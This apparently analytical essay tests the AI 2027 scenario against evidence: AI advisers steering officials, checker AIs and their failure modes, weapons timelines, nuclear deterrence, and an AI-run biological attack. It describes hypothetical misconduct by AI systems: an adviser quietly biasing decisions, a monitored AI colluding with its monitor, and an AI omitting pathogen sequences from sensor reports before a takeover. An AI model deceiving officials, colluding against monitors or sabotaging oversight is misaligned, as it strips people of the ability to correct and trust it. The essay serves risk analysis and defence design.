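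Agent-5 also differs from the lobbyists in the study because it works for both sides. Opposing lobbyists counter each other's arguments, but the senator who wants the zones and the senator who opposes them may both be asking Agent-5 for advice. It knows what each of them would accept in exchange for a vote. The 100 senators form 4,950 possible pairs, far too many for a human broker to follow closely. Agent-5 could search every pair for deals that both senators liked and propose only those that also suited its own plans.

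The experiments on AI advice involve one person at a time, so they don't show how well such brokering would work. If Agent-5 misrepresented what one senator wanted to another, a short phone call between them could expose it. It would do better to propose honest deals and choose the ones that benefit it.

### A loyal AI for every decision-maker

Officials also have rivals who want to expose their mistakes, staff who may disagree with the AI, and contacts outside government. These people protect an official from being steered only while they are independent of the AI. If the staff write their memos with Agent-5 and the rivals ask it for their criticisms, an official can consult all of them and still get only Agent-5's views.

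In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin proposes loyal personal AIs, which would restore some independence. A superhuman persuader would then face a person helped by "a slightly less Wildly Superintelligent analyzer". He admits that giving everybody such an AI in time would be very hard. But he argues that if a few years decide everything, it would be enough to start with politicians, civil servants and programmers at the AI companies, many of whom already consult several AIs.

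A weaker AI can usefully check a stronger one's advice because checking is often easier than inventing. It can notice, for example, that a cited report doesn't exist or contradicts the claim. If an adviser gives an official 1,000 pieces of advice in a year and five are lies, a checker with an even chance of spotting each lie has a 97 per cent chance of catching at least one. With a one in ten chance of spotting each lie, it has a 41 per cent chance. If the adviser is far more capable than the checker, the chance of spotting each lie might be close to zero.

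False alarms are a further problem. A checker that wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the honest advice would raise about 20 false alarms a year, alongside two or three correct warnings if it spotted half the lies. An official who investigated every warning could still find those lies, but a busy one would probably start ignoring the warnings. Similarly, in AI 2027, OpenBrain had lie detectors for its AIs all along but ignored them because they gave so many false alarms.

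An AI checker that tests only whether statements are true would also miss the trick with the ten studies. It would have to search for evidence itself to notice what the adviser had left out. For many important decisions, it would need classified papers, which an official can't lawfully load onto a private device. The government would therefore have to install the checker on its secure networks and keep the adviser from tampering with it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes a more modest aid, an interface that points out manipulative tactics during a conversation. That could help against flattery or false urgency, but less against a calm, well-sourced briefing with one important omission.

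A checker from the same company as the adviser may share its mistakes or loyalties. If two checkers each spotted half the lies, together they would miss a quarter of them if they were independent, but about half if they were copies of each other. In AI 2027's race ending, OpenBrain uses Agent-4 to help monitor Agent-5, but the two are colluding, and Agent-2, which does most of the monitoring, is far too weak for the job.

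But the slowdown ending shows how even copies of the same AI can expose its lies. OpenBrain's researchers isolate several earlier versions of Agent-4 and ask each the same questions about its past research. The copies contradict one another because they can't agree on a story. A government could likewise put one question to several copies that can't communicate. This would catch invented details more reliably than a simple lie that every copy would choose independently.

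Buying the checker from another company avoids some of these problems, and the Pentagon's plan to use models from several companies is a start, but changing the supplier would not make the checker loyal. The news site Parameter reports that Buterin himself has warned that AI models may contain hidden backdoors that serve their developers. The writer Gwern Branwen proposes an AI that imitates one person's values and preferences, which he calls a *guardian angel*, but its owner would still have to trust the model it is built on. Kokotajlo doubts that anyone in the race ending could build a trustworthy guardian angel in time, and adds that Agent-5 might already be undermining the builders.

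His objection is strong for 2028 but weaker for earlier years. A government could install independent checkers while AIs were still too weak to conspire, and require their use for major decisions from then on. Agent-5 would then have to persuade officials to remove an existing safeguard, and Baumgartner's results suggest that this is harder than blocking a new one.

### A trial with experienced officials

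Researchers could test the scenario's account of political advice by hiring retired civil servants, diplomats and military officers to run a simulated ministry for six weeks. Each would make about 60 decisions with an AI adviser and earn a bonus for good results. For some participants, the adviser would secretly favour a particular option in three decisions and give its honest best advice on the rest. All participants would be told at the start that some advisers had a hidden aim. This would make participants more suspicious than the officials in AI 2027, so any effect would be stronger evidence for the scenario's account.

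If half the participants normally chose the option in question, each group would need about 390 decisions for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 60 per cent. At three decisions each, that means about 130 people per group, and somewhat more because one person's decisions tend to be alike. One group would work alone with the biased adviser. Three more would use the same adviser but also have either human staff who used no AI, a weaker checker from a different company, or a weaker checker from the adviser's own company. A fifth group would have an honest adviser for comparison. Recruiting at least 650 experienced officials would be expensive, but a government that planned to put AI advisers in every ministry could afford it.

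The researchers would record the decisions, how many participants noticed the hidden aim, and whether people checked the adviser's claims less often in the sixth week than in the first. If participants regularly made the decisions the biased adviser favoured and checked its claims less over time, AI 2027's account of politics would look realistic even without superhuman charm. If ordinary staff or a weaker checker removed most of the effect, an AI would have to capture them too before it could steer a government. Repeating the trial with stronger advisers and the same checkers would show how much stronger an adviser could be before the checkers failed.

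## Whether new weapons could arrive within months and defeat nuclear deterrence

In AI 2027, Agent-5 promises the American military in mid-2028 weapons that can resist whatever China produces "within a few months". This may mean that the weapons will be ready by then, or only that they will beat anything China could make by then. Both countries have their new arsenals in 2029, so the weapons arrive roughly 6 to 18 months after the promise.

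The scenario lists more ideas in a footnote, besides the insect-sized and bird-sized drones and the missile interceptors. A few thousand undersea drones would find enemy nuclear submarines, follow them and attack them all at once. Spies would smuggle in small explosive drones and launch them in swarms at data centres and bases a few kilometres away. Agent-5 would also plan operations and do much of the work of nearly a million American intelligence staff.

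Once officers agreed, Agent-5 could start on planning and intelligence analysis within weeks, because this work uses data the armed forces already have and doesn't need a factory. New drones and interceptors have to go through design, testing, production and training, which usually take years for anything complicated.

### How long weapons have taken

| Programme | Start | First working example | First use or readiness | Slowest part |
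|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 1942 | July 1945 | August 1945 | Building plants to make uranium and plutonium |
| F-35 fighter | October 2001 | December 2006 | July 2015 | Flight testing and software |
| Ukrainian attack drones | 2022 | 2022 | 2022, with over a million built in 2024 | Getting parts and training pilots |

The Manhattan Project took about three years with almost unlimited money and many of the world's best physicists. Most of its roughly $2 billion went on the plants that made enriched uranium and plutonium. In 1944, tests on plutonium from an early reactor showed that the planned plutonium bomb would fail, and the scientists needed another year to develop and test a different design. A superintelligence might have foreseen that problem, but it would still have had to build the plants.

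The F-35 took almost 14 years from the main contract to the first combat-ready squadron. Its test aircraft flew about 17,000 hours before the main test programme ended in 2018. A hundred aircraft flying two hours a day could fly that many hours in 85 days, so most of the delay came from finding faults, fixing them and flying again. To test so many aircraft at once, a company would have to build them before it knew the design worked. The Pentagon did start production early, and then had to pay to modify aircraft it had already bought.

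Simple weapons can develop quickly, as they did in the war in Ukraine. Ukrainian soldiers and volunteers began by fitting explosives to adapted racing drones. The parts were cheap and already on sale, and units could test a change in combat within days. Countermeasures came quickly too. When jamming cut the radio link between pilots and their drones, Russia began using drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable, and Ukraine followed.

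### Which stages a superintelligence could shorten

Suppose a new small drone normally takes 18 months and a new missile interceptor nine years. Suppose also that Agent-5 designs 200 times faster than people, gets through testing three times faster, and halves the time for production and training. These figures are only assumptions, but they illustrate which stages would take the most time.

| Stage | Small drone now | Small drone with Agent-5 | Interceptor now | Interceptor with Agent-5 |
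|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 6 months | 1 day | 3 years | 5 days |
| Testing | 6 months | 2 months | 3 years | 12 months |
| Setting up production | 4 months | 2 months | 2 years | 12 months |
| Training | 2 months | 1 month | 1 year | 6 months |
| Total | 18 months | About 5 months | 9 years | About 2½ years |

If work began in mid-2028, the drone would be ready by the end of that year, as the scenario requires. The interceptor would be ready at the end of 2030, several months after the biological attack. Agent-5 could have it ready at the end of 2029 by building the factories during testing, but might then have to rebuild them. The dates in AI 2027 therefore look reasonable for simple drones and very optimistic for missile defence.

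Production might be the hardest stage to complete in half the time. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander bases his case for fast factory-building on companies that already know how to make similar things, as Ford did before it built bombers. That experience would help with drones, which use the same motors and batteries as many consumer goods. But there is no existing industry of undersea hunters or orbiting interceptors to convert.

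The political scientist James Fearon doubts that brilliant designs would speed up the later stages much. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he points out that a new drone swarm would still have to be manufactured, and would still require thousands of small decisions on which people and departments disagree. AI 2027 avoids much of this by having Agent-5 make the decisions in the special economic zones, so the speed of its weapons programme depends on how much authority political leaders give Agent-5. Self-flying weapons would also need no pilots, but officers would still have to learn when to trust them and how to keep them from attacking their own side.

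### How close today's drones are to those in the story

The attack drones used in Ukraine typically carry a kilogram or two of explosives and fly for perhaps 20 minutes. Most have a human pilot, although some can steer themselves for the last part of the flight. The smuggled swarms in AI 2027 would need the same payload and range but would have to operate without a radio link. That is a modest step, and Ukraine has already smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields.

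Bird-sized drones also exist. The Black Hornet 4, a pocket-sized military helicopter drone, weighs about 70 grams, can fly for about half an hour, and carries cameras but no weapon. To hunt insect-sized drones, as in the scenario, it would have to spot, chase and catch something much smaller than itself in wind and poor light, thousands of times over. More than 10,000 drones have flown at once in light shows, but along planned routes and with nobody trying to stop them.

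The insects are much further away. In 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that a flying robot lighter than a paperclip had hovered for about 17 minutes. It flew indoors and drew its power through wires. The scenario's insects would have to carry their own power, sensors and poison, cross a battlefield and recognise a soldier. Researchers build such robots by hand in small numbers, whereas an army would want millions. Real insects fly freely at this size, so engineers will probably overcome these obstacles eventually, but getting from the laboratory to the battlefield in three years would be extraordinarily fast.

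Large numbers of simple drones may matter more than a few exotic ones. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examined AI's effects on war in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues, 2026). In one of the report's examples, 950 cheap drones beat a smaller force of better ones, according to ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots*. The report uses a mathematical model from the time of the First World War. In the best-known model of that period, Frederick Lanchester's square law, a force's strength is the quality of its weapons multiplied by the square of their number. Under that law, a force of 300 drones would need drones about ten times as effective to draw against 950.

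Such swarms could decide a battle, but Fearon thinks they would help defenders more than attackers, because an army has to cross open ground to take territory. He also argues that no battlefield weapon makes it safe to invade a country that can destroy the invader's cities.

### Why nuclear weapons limit a stronger opponent

Nuclear deterrence depends on a "second strike", the ability to hit back after a nuclear attack. Countries protect this ability by spreading their weapons among buried silos, aircraft, submarines and trucks. A "splendid first strike" would destroy all these weapons at once. An attacker could also try to cut the links between leaders and launch crews, or shoot down whatever the victim launched.

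Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to wrestling, in which the stronger side can throw the weaker. Between nuclear powers, he says, a crisis is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The country that cares more can win even if it is much poorer. Together, the United States and South Korea have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, but they have been unable to make it give up its nuclear weapons.

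A superintelligence that only made its country richer and better armed would therefore not give that country complete power over a nuclear rival. Alexander, in the Astral Codex Ten post, compares superintelligence to a nuclear monopoly, which he thinks would win every conflict for a country willing to use it. The United States had such a monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not conquer the Soviet Union, partly for moral and political reasons. It also had few bombs at first, because making them took much longer than inventing them.

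### The case that AI could disarm a nuclear power

Govind Pimpale, an AI policy researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks a large lead in AI could make a disarming attack realistic by the mid-2030s. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that such an attack is physically possible but has so far been too expensive to attempt.

Pimpale would use a large fleet of radar satellites to search for missile trucks and for the faint wake that a moving submarine can leave on the surface. Other satellites could use lasers to detect even a stationary submarine within about 200 metres of the surface, at least in clear weather. Undersea drones would then follow each submarine. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would shoot down any missiles that survived the first strike. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, which he thinks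 might reduce the deaths from millions to tens of thousands and so weaken the moral barrier to attacking.

His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, defending against missiles costs ten times as much as building them. Pimpale expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper for the leading country, which would cut the interceptor's cost to $1 million, the same as the missile's. In his own example it falls to $100,000, a hundredfold reduction. The figures are only illustrative, but equal costs would not be enough, because the country with the missiles could also add cheap decoys.

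Pimpale's evidence, the accounts of two rocket companies, gives some reason to doubt even the tenfold cost reduction. The companies spend about half to just over two thirds of their money on research and administration. If AI did all of that work for free, their rockets would be only two to three times cheaper. A tenfold reduction would also require AI to cut manufacturing costs by two thirds or more. Pimpale argues that much of the manufacturing cost is also office work, and that expensive parts would get cheaper too. For example, a satellite's star tracker can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand dollars. Savings that large are plausible for some parts, but they are a lot to assume for a whole missile defence.

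His estimate does not require superintelligence or better robots. AI 2027 has both by 2029, and they could bring his date forward. But he also assumes that one country has a large lead in AI, whereas in the scenario the Chinese AI is close enough behind to help China build a rival arsenal.

### The case that some weapons would survive

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, accept that AI could make submarines, missile trucks and incoming warheads easier to track, but think an attacker would still struggle to destroy them all. They made this case in the *Foreign Affairs* article *The end of mutual assured destruction?* and discussed it on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026.

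Missile defence shows why stopping almost all of an enemy's nuclear weapons isn't enough to defeat deterrence. Suppose that 200 warheads are incoming and the defence has a 95 per cent chance of stopping each one. On average, ten will get through, and the chance that none does is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 29,000. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping all 200, the defence would need about a 99.95 per cent chance of stopping each one. Its owner would need about 5,700 realistic tests in a row without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that it was that good.

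The odds improve if the attacker strikes first. If a first strike destroyed 95 per cent of the 200 warheads and the defence then stopped 95 per cent of the rest, an average of half a warhead would get through. This is the best argument for Pimpale's combination of hunting and interception, but the attacker would still have about a 39 per cent chance of being hit.

Even that figure assumes that each warhead survives or fails independently, which is wrong for warheads on the same submarine. If an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of ten submarines, it has only about a 60 per cent chance of destroying all ten. Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so one surviving submarine could get about ten warheads past a defence that stops 95 per cent of them.

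#### Submarines and trucks

Submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar and most other signals except low-frequency sound. Modern ones are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. If 5,000 undersea drones were spread evenly over the oceans, each would have to watch about 72,000 square kilometres, an area slightly larger than the Republic of Ireland. Winter-Levy adds that most such drones have little endurance and can't communicate secretly over long distances.

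AI 2027's drones could avoid much of this search by waiting near naval bases and following submarines out. The United States tracked many Soviet submarines between the 1960s and 1980s, partly because the submarines had to pass through narrow stretches of sea. But Russia and China keep their submarines fairly close to home, where they can protect them, and a drone with a small battery can't follow a nuclear-powered submarine for months. Countries can also play recordings of submarine noise underwater to lure the drones away.

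AI may do better against missile trucks, since governments already collect more satellite images than analysts can study. But a country can cheaply hang netting over roads, move its trucks under cloud or at night, and build dummies. If it had nine dummies for each of 100 real trucks, the attacker would have to tell them apart almost perfectly or hit 1,000 targets. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* quotes the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who calls AI a "fog of war machine", which could help a country hide as much as it helped an enemy search.

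#### Interceptors and other ways to deliver a bomb

A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. Agent-5 could do 100 hours of thinking in that time, but an interceptor would still have to be close enough to reach the missile. Interceptors in low orbit circle the Earth, so most are out of range at any moment. If one in 20 were within range, a country would need 20,000 in orbit to have 1,000 available.

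Winter-Levy says the American government is considering a defence that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop nuclear weapons delivered in other ways. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to travel thousands of miles, and Fearon suggests that a desperate country might smuggle bombs into its enemy's territory in advance. Fearon thinks an AI would need something close to mind control over everyone involved to guarantee that none of these methods worked.

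### How far the sceptics' case applies to AI 2027

Both sides of the nuclear debate expect countries to respond to new threats, so the outcome depends largely on who moves faster. Winter-Levy and Lalwani admit that a very sudden advance in AI could open a dangerous "window of vulnerability" before a rival had adapted. Rivals would notice an ocean full of sensors or a huge missile shield, but they might not notice that an AI had become much better at finding missile trucks in old satellite photographs. Because intelligence software could improve unnoticed and needs no factory, it is probably the most sudden threat to deterrence in AI 2027.

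Even then, a president would have to risk many cities on a prediction that nobody could test. Some strategists would accept a less than perfect attack, because losing two cities is very different from losing 20. American policy has long aimed to limit damage this way. Others think any attack that leaves the enemy a few warheads is pointless, since no political goal is worth several destroyed cities. More capable AI wouldn't settle this argument, because it is about how much loss a leader will accept.

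A hostile AI might accept more damage from a nuclear attack than any president would. It would have no voters or family to lose, only the data centres, power stations and factories it needed. In the scenario, these are still few and run by people in December 2027, so nuclear weapons are a serious threat to Agent-5. By 2030 the robot economy covers much of the world, and ten warheads might hardly slow it down. Fearon, Winter-Levy and Lalwani write about rival states, and Fearon says he has no considered view on AIs that act for themselves. Their arguments support the view that no country could safely disarm another, but they don't show that nuclear weapons would deter an AI with factories across much of the world.

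The AI might also avoid the problem by subverting nuclear command from within. Fearon recommends keeping nuclear command systems disconnected from outside networks, but he is not sure what anyone could do if an AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who run them. Agent-5 has an easier way in, because American commanders are already bringing it into their forces. If they gave it a role in nuclear command, it could delay an order or report a false attack without having to find any submarines. Governments can prevent that by keeping AI out of those systems, which is much easier than defending against a new weapon.

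### Signs that would change the estimate

The most useful evidence would be development times in military programmes that rely heavily on AI. Governments could publish the time from contract to first working model, the time from that model to a unit ready for combat, and the number of redesigns in between. The F-35 took more than eight years to get from first working model to combat readiness. If AI-assisted programmes cut that to two years for several complicated weapons, with fewer redesigns each time, AI 2027's arsenals of 2029 would look much more plausible, but a shorter design stage alone would make little difference.

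The first milestone for the insect-sized drones would be a robot that flew outdoors in a breeze for 20 minutes on its own power while carrying a camera. The next would be a factory that made thousands a month. If researchers reached the first but were still building each robot by hand years later, the drones would remain laboratory prototypes.

Missile defences need to be tested against large salvos that include decoys a separate team has designed and kept secret. Analysts should also compare the price of each interceptor with the price of the extra missile or decoy it has to stop. Pimpale's case would be much stronger if interceptors became several times cheaper than both the missile and the decoy and still worked in these tests.

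Progress in tracking submarines will be harder to see, because navies keep it secret. But outsiders can watch how nuclear powers respond. They might move submarines closer to home, build many more dummy trucks, or prepare to launch missiles on the first warning of an attack. Such changes would show that governments feared for their second strike, though those fears could be mistaken. In another chapter of the book by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe a rival's AI can do. A false belief that one side was about to gain a disarming strike could therefore start a war before anyone had built the weapons.

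## Whether a biological attack could kill nearly everyone

Nuclear weapons deter an attack only if the victims learn of it in time to strike back. In AI 2027's race ending, Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone in mid-2030 with a dozen pathogens that spread without causing symptoms until a chemical spray triggers them, so most people would be dead before anyone thought of retaliating.

### Four obstacles

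Consensus-1 would have to make such pathogens, spread them unnoticed, reach almost everyone and deal with the survivors.

No known pathogen behaves as the story requires. Some infections cause no symptoms for years in most carriers, but people differ in age, genes and past illnesses, so a few usually fall ill early. Pathogens also mutate as they spread, and a feature that doesn't help them spread tends to disappear. Consensus-1 could run simulations and small tests, but it couldn't realistically test the whole attack without carrying it out. Such pathogens may still be possible, but nobody has shown that they are.

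The attack also depends heavily on secrecy, because people would isolate themselves if warned. A single laboratory could warn them if it found the same unfamiliar genetic sequence in healthy people from several cities. The longer the pathogens spread without causing symptoms, the more chances laboratories would have to find them.

Epidemics usually end before they reach everyone. In the simplest textbook model, everybody is equally likely to meet everybody else. If each early case infects three others, the epidemic ends with about 6 per cent of the population, or 480 million people, uninfected. If each early case infects 15 others, which is about as contagious as measles, the model leaves only about 2,400 people uninfected. But the model assumes that islanders and submarine crews meet strangers as often as Londoners do. Releasing a dozen pathogens wouldn't infect many more isolated people,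 since the isolation that protected them from one would protect them from the rest. The chemical spray would also have to reach the people who were infected.

AI 2027 has drones hunt down the survivors. This makes the attack less dependent on perfect pathogens and more dependent on the robot economy.

### RAND's search for a way to cause extinction

In 2025 a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND studied whether AI could kill every human being. The scientist, Michael Vermeer, describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* Their hypothesis was that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and they tried to disprove it. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear war, pathogens or climate change, not whether it would want to.

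They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, even if it launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. Climate change came closer to refuting their hypothesis, because a few hundred megatons of the most powerful greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable, though an AI would have to produce the gases in secret.

The difficulty with pathogens was killing the last few people. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the species, and a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000. To leave fewer than 4,000, an attacker would have to kill all but one person in two million. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably come close to 100 per cent lethality, and that an AI could spread them around the world quickly. But the AI would still have to reach communities that had cut themselves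 off. The researchers couldn't determine whether this was a likely route to extinction, but wrote that they "cannot rule out the possibility", as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

The team concluded that an AI would fail unless it had all four of the following:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems involved, such as factories or weapons
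- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without human maintenance

Today's AIs clearly lack the last of these. If enough people died, the power stations and data centres would stop, and so would the AI. By 2030 in AI 2027, Consensus-1 has all four, including robots that can maintain its infrastructure. RAND's list therefore isn't much of an objection to the scenario, though it is a good description of what the plot needs.

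In its pathogen scenario, RAND expects communities to isolate themselves because they can see a pandemic coming, and it considered this isolation the most important obstacle. In AI 2027, nobody falls ill until the infection is almost everywhere. If a pathogen could spread silently like this, it would remove much of that obstacle.

RAND also set a stricter standard than AI 2027 needs, which was extinction. An attack that killed 99 per cent of people would leave 80 million alive and so fall short of that standard, but it would still kill "nearly everyone", and the survivors would have little chance against an army of robots. However, the researchers' failure to rule something out is only weak evidence that it would work, because they were reasoning about technology that doesn't exist and had no experiments on which to base a probability.

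The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that warns about threats to humanity's survival, objects in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that an AI wouldn't need to kill everyone at once. It could take control first and then cause extinction by any method, over any length of time. The group's example is the Netherlands in 1940, a country of nine million that surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. The German army had already invaded, so the example shows that an attacker with such an army can force a surrender while killing relatively few people. It doesn't show that an AI could get such an army. But the objection fits AI 2027 well, since people have lost control of the robots before Consensus-1 releases anything.

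### A trial with novices in a real laboratory

The best experimental evidence on AI and hands-on biology concerns people with almost no experience of it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots would help novices complete laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The virus they tried to produce was harmless. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AIs of the time, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off.

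Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance. The researchers had planned the trial assuming rates of 40.4 per cent with AI and 18.8 per cent without.

| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Kept cells alive and growing | 68.8% | 55.3% |

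The AI may still have helped a little. Participants who had it got further through almost every task, and those of them who succeeded at growing cells tended to do so sooner. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial would probably not have detected even a doubling of the odds of success.

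Wrong advice seems to have been part of the problem. The AIs often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and told them to order the wrong materials. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND later found frequent errors in the transcripts, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. Both groups of participants rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI, perhaps because a video can show what a healthy cell looks like.

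Novices gained much more from AI on biology tasks they could do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues, reports that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The paper's headline figure of a 4.16-fold improvement compares odds; accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold. The two studies suggest that an AI's score on a written test is a poor guide to what its user can do in a laboratory.

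Many biosecurity experts have found this gap reassuring. They argue that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that this reassurance may be mistaken, and the trial gives that view some support. Experts had expected growing cells to be hard because it requires tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the novices without AI managed it.

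The trial is weak evidence about what Consensus-1 could do. It measured how well beginners could follow advice from the AIs of mid-2025, whereas the scenario's superintelligence runs its own laboratories and doesn't rely on beginners. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which might stop a lone terrorist but would hardly stop an AI that controls much of the world's industry. However, the trial's task was easier in one way, because participants repeated known procedures and Consensus-1 would have to invent new ones.

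The results are more relevant to 2028, when Agent-5 still directs human workers through their phones and glasses. Repeating the trial with the latest AIs and live video would show how far an AI could replace experts by guiding other people through the manual work.

### What developers say about novel weapons

AI developers test whether their systems can help with biological weapons, and some of these tests resemble the scenario more closely than the trial does. Anthropic has one threshold, CB-1, for help with existing chemical or biological weapons and another, CB-2, for help with new ones. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's criteria, an AI reaches CB-2 if it can significantly help teams with experts and moderate resources to make and use weapons far more damaging than Covid-19.

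Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos Preview fell short of CB-2, partly because it was bad at judging how complicated an experiment should be. In its June 2026 report on the tests of *Claude Fable 5* and Mythos 5, the company also put both models below the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July Anthropic also placed Claude Opus 5 at CB-1.

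These judgements rely heavily on human opinion. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment from September, found that Anthropic's case rested mostly on exercises in which people worked with the AI and judged it poor at strategy, original ideas and reliable technical guidance. A superintelligence would by definition be better than any human at all three, so the assessments give no reason to think these weaknesses would last.

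OpenAI has begun to test whether its AIs can predict the results of experiments. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner 2026) describes a test that uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. The AI reads about an experiment and estimates the probability that it will support a given hypothesis. In another test, the AI has to carry out genetic work on three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. Reliable predictions would reduce the number of experiments an AI needs, but 21 results are too few to show how well it would predict results in biology unlike anything in its training data.

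An AI that crossed CB-2 would still be far from capable of the attack in AI 2027. By common estimates of excess deaths, Covid-19 killed roughly 20 million people, or about one in 400. A weapon that killed ten times as many would leave more than 97 per cent of people alive.

Real AI systems are also well short of acting alone. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* found no public evidence that an AI agent had ever started a biological weapons project by itself. AIs have helped design complete new viruses, but RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) points out that these infect bacteria, not people. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, written by a bioengineering researcher for War on the Rocks, says that current AI tools can already beat experts at some tasks involved in altering existing viruses, but that they can't invent one from nothing and their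 users still need materials from the biology industry. The article therefore argues that the best defence for now is to get better at stopping pandemics of known viruses.

### Buterin's countermeasures

Buterin also starts with ordinary pandemic defences, but expects much better versions of them by 2030. In *My response to AI 2027*, he proposes cleaning indoor air with filters, ventilation and ultraviolet light, which he thinks could cut the spread of airborne disease fourfold. Devices that detect infection within hours could cut it threefold if infected people then stayed at home. Strengthening the immune defences of the nose and lungs could cut it by a further factor of 1.5.

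If the three measures work independently, together they would cut transmission 18-fold (4 × 3 × 1.5). In a population without immunity or precautions, a person with measles infects perhaps 12 to 18 others. The measures would reduce that to between 0.7 and 1. An outbreak shrinks when each case causes fewer than one new case, so they would be about enough to stop measles.

That calculation assumes the measures apply wherever people infect one another. Suppose instead that half of all transmission happens where none of them apply, for example in crowded homes without filters, among people who have neither the devices nor the treatment. Only the other half then falls to one eighteenth, so total transmission is 0.5 + 0.5/18 = 0.53 of its original level, a cut of only 1.9-fold.

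| Share of transmission the measures miss | Overall cut in spread | New infections per case, starting from 15 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18-fold | 0.8 |
| 1% | 15-fold | 1.0 |
| 10% | 6.7-fold | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1.9-fold | 7.9 |

If the measures miss half of all transmission, they can at most halve the total, however effective they are where they apply. For a disease as contagious as measles, installing them in places that lack them would therefore do far more good than improving them where they already exist. If the disease were less contagious, with each case infecting three others, the measures could miss almost 30 per cent of transmission and still end the outbreak.

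Measures that fail to stop an outbreak can still slow it. If 1,000 people were infected at the start and each case infected 15 others, the infection could reach eight billion people in about six rounds of transmission. At 7.9 new infections per case it would take about eight rounds, and at 2.3 about 19. These figures ignore the slowdown as fewer people are left to infect. With one round a week, cutting the spread 6.7-fold would add about three months, which would help only if somebody noticed the infection and used the time.

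To detect a new pathogen, Buterin relies on methods that read all the genetic material in a sample of air or sewage and can pick out sequences nobody has seen before. The PCR tests familiar from the Covid-19 pandemic look only for known sequences, so they would miss it. Buterin thinks a silent pathogen could hardly spread worldwide undetected if enough places used the broader methods continuously. He also imagines a wearable device that would make and inject treatments as soon as its owner was infected.

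He admits that a biological war against an AI would still be extremely dangerous. His defences also don't cover mirror life or the insect-sized drones, though he doubts that either could produce the sudden, complete victory in the story. But he argues that people don't need to be sure of winning, because an AI that was already powerful might decide not to risk an attack that had a high chance of even partly failing.

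### An AI that controls the laboratories and sensors

The strongest reply is that by 2030 the attacker controls the defences. Demski makes this objection to Buterin in general terms. Kokotajlo applies it to the wearable device, which he expects OpenBrain's AIs to sabotage if that would help their plans.

This reply is much stronger against some of Buterin's measures than others. An air filter removes particles no matter who designed it, and its owner can check it with a cheap particle counter. A network of sensors is much easier to corrupt, because the AI that analyses the samples only has to leave one sequence out of its reports, and people would see a working system that had found nothing. Without the threefold benefit from early notice, Buterin's 18-fold cut in transmission falls to sixfold, even if the other measures reach everybody. Each person with a measles-like infection would still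 infect two or three others.

Independent laboratories would make the omission much harder to hide. If 1,000 laboratories each had a 1 per cent chance of spotting and reporting the new sequence, the chance that at least one did so would be above 99.99 per cent. But if they all sent their data to the same hostile AI for analysis, they might all miss it. Detection therefore depends less on the number of laboratories than on whether some of them analyse their data without Consensus-1.

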